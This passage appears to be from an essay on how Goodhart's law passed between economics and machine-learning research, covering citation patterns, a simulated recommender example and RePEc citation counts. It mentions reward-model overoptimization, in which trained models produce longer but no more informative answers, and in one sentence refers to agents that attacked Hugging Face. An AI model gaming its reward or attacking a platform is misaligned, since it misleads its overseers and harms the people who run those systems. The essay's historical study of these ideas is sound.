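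El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite the most work from economics and social science. They cite Lucas and Campbell for ideas related to Goodhart's law, and take the connection with Lucas from a 2003 essay on the law's history by the economists Chrystal and Mizen. They also cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield on contracts, in a list of works on alignment. They don't take an assumption or a result from any of these works.

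The economic research that matters to their argument is about markets. Their theorems hold whether or not heavy tails are common, but would have little practical importance if heavy tails were rare. They therefore cite studies of asset prices and online sales, among other fields, to argue that heavy tails are common. One of these studies found that borrowing by investors produces extreme price movements. Another estimated how much a large trade moves the price against the trader, which they compare to how a deployed algorithm changes its surroundings.

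El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simulated recommender system to show that a measure can correlate strongly with a goal and still be a poor way to choose the best option. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has shown, and the designers' test underestimates how fast. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the test's score and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the system with the best test score produced a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best candidate produced 56,539. An economist would probably see this as related to the Lucas critique, since the test relies on a wrong estimate of how people respond. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite Lucas's paper but do not make the connection.

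Their references may omit Hennessy and Goodhart simply because the list stops at 2021, although the paper is dated 2024. According to a footnote, the paper stalled while one author worked at Google, because reviewers there objected to a passage that named YouTube.

These theorists seem to have drawn more on AI researchers' accounts of the law than on economists'. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, interprets its experiments using Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories. For example, a reward model may learn that long answers are good because informative answers tend to be long. Training then produces longer answers that are no more informative, which is a causal failure. The researchers did not expect adversarial failures because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that were.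 The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough, so the warning now applies.

### Who cites whom in economics

RePEc, an index of economics research, lists six works that cite Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. One is by Manheim. Another concerns the reliability of machine learning in nuclear power plants, and a third concerns a standard for reporting research projects. A fourth, by Oliver Braganza, uses economic reasoning to model why scientists might rationally choose samples too small for reliable results.

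The remaining two are about economic policy. In 2019 Prasanna Gai, Isabel Schnabel and co-authors cited the paper in a report on complex regulation for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. The law returned to bank regulation through the work of two AI researchers. In 2025 Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner cited the paper in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The titles alone don't show whether any of these authors used the four categories or only needed a reference for the law.

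RePEc's entry for the journal version of Hennessy and Goodhart's paper listed no citations when it was last updated in March 2025, and the entry for the LSE copy lists none either. Both entries are incomplete, because Karwowski and colleagues cited the paper in 2023 and Gamba and Hennessy cited it in a 2024 draft. An economics index can easily miss papers by computer scientists, and it may divide one work's citations among several versions. Of the three citing papers that can be named, two are in computer science and the third shares an author with the original.

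Economists have adopted machine-learning terms mainly to discuss prediction. Hennessy and Goodhart write about Ridge, Lasso and "training data" alongside incentive-compatible manipulation, a phrase from their own field. Gamba and Hennessy cite machine-learning studies that predict defaults, but their own model has an "econometrician" who estimates coefficients by standard methods. In the 2020 version of the Kenyan study, Björkegren and colleagues put "adversarial machine learning" and "covariate shift" in quotation marks and explain both. Covariate shift means that the test data differ from the training data. They add that in their case the relationship between behaviour and outcome also changes, because people react to the rule. In the parts of this literature that deal with gamed data, the usual word is "manipulation", and "reward hacking" does not appear.

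Economists, like machine-learning researchers, have credited Goodhart with the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of his law. Björkegren and colleagues, for example, attribute to his 1975 paper the remark that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target.

A citation shows that an author had come across a work, but not that the work influenced them. The reinforcement-learning paper, for example, has only one sentence on Hennessy and Goodhart. A work can also influence an author who doesn't cite it. Kwa and colleagues mention in a footnote that one of their models could describe a "satisficing" agent, which accepts anything above a threshold. Herbert Simon brought that word into economics in the 1950s, but the footnote does not credit him.

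Economic ideas can also reach machine-learning papers indirectly. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that the economics of incomplete contracts inspired Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a robot with a partial objective. Karwowski and colleagues cite that model, as do Kwa and colleagues, who use it to argue that extreme optimisation can do harm when quality and error compete for resources. Kwa and colleagues' argument therefore relies partly on an economic idea about contracts, but a count of the economists they cite would not show this.
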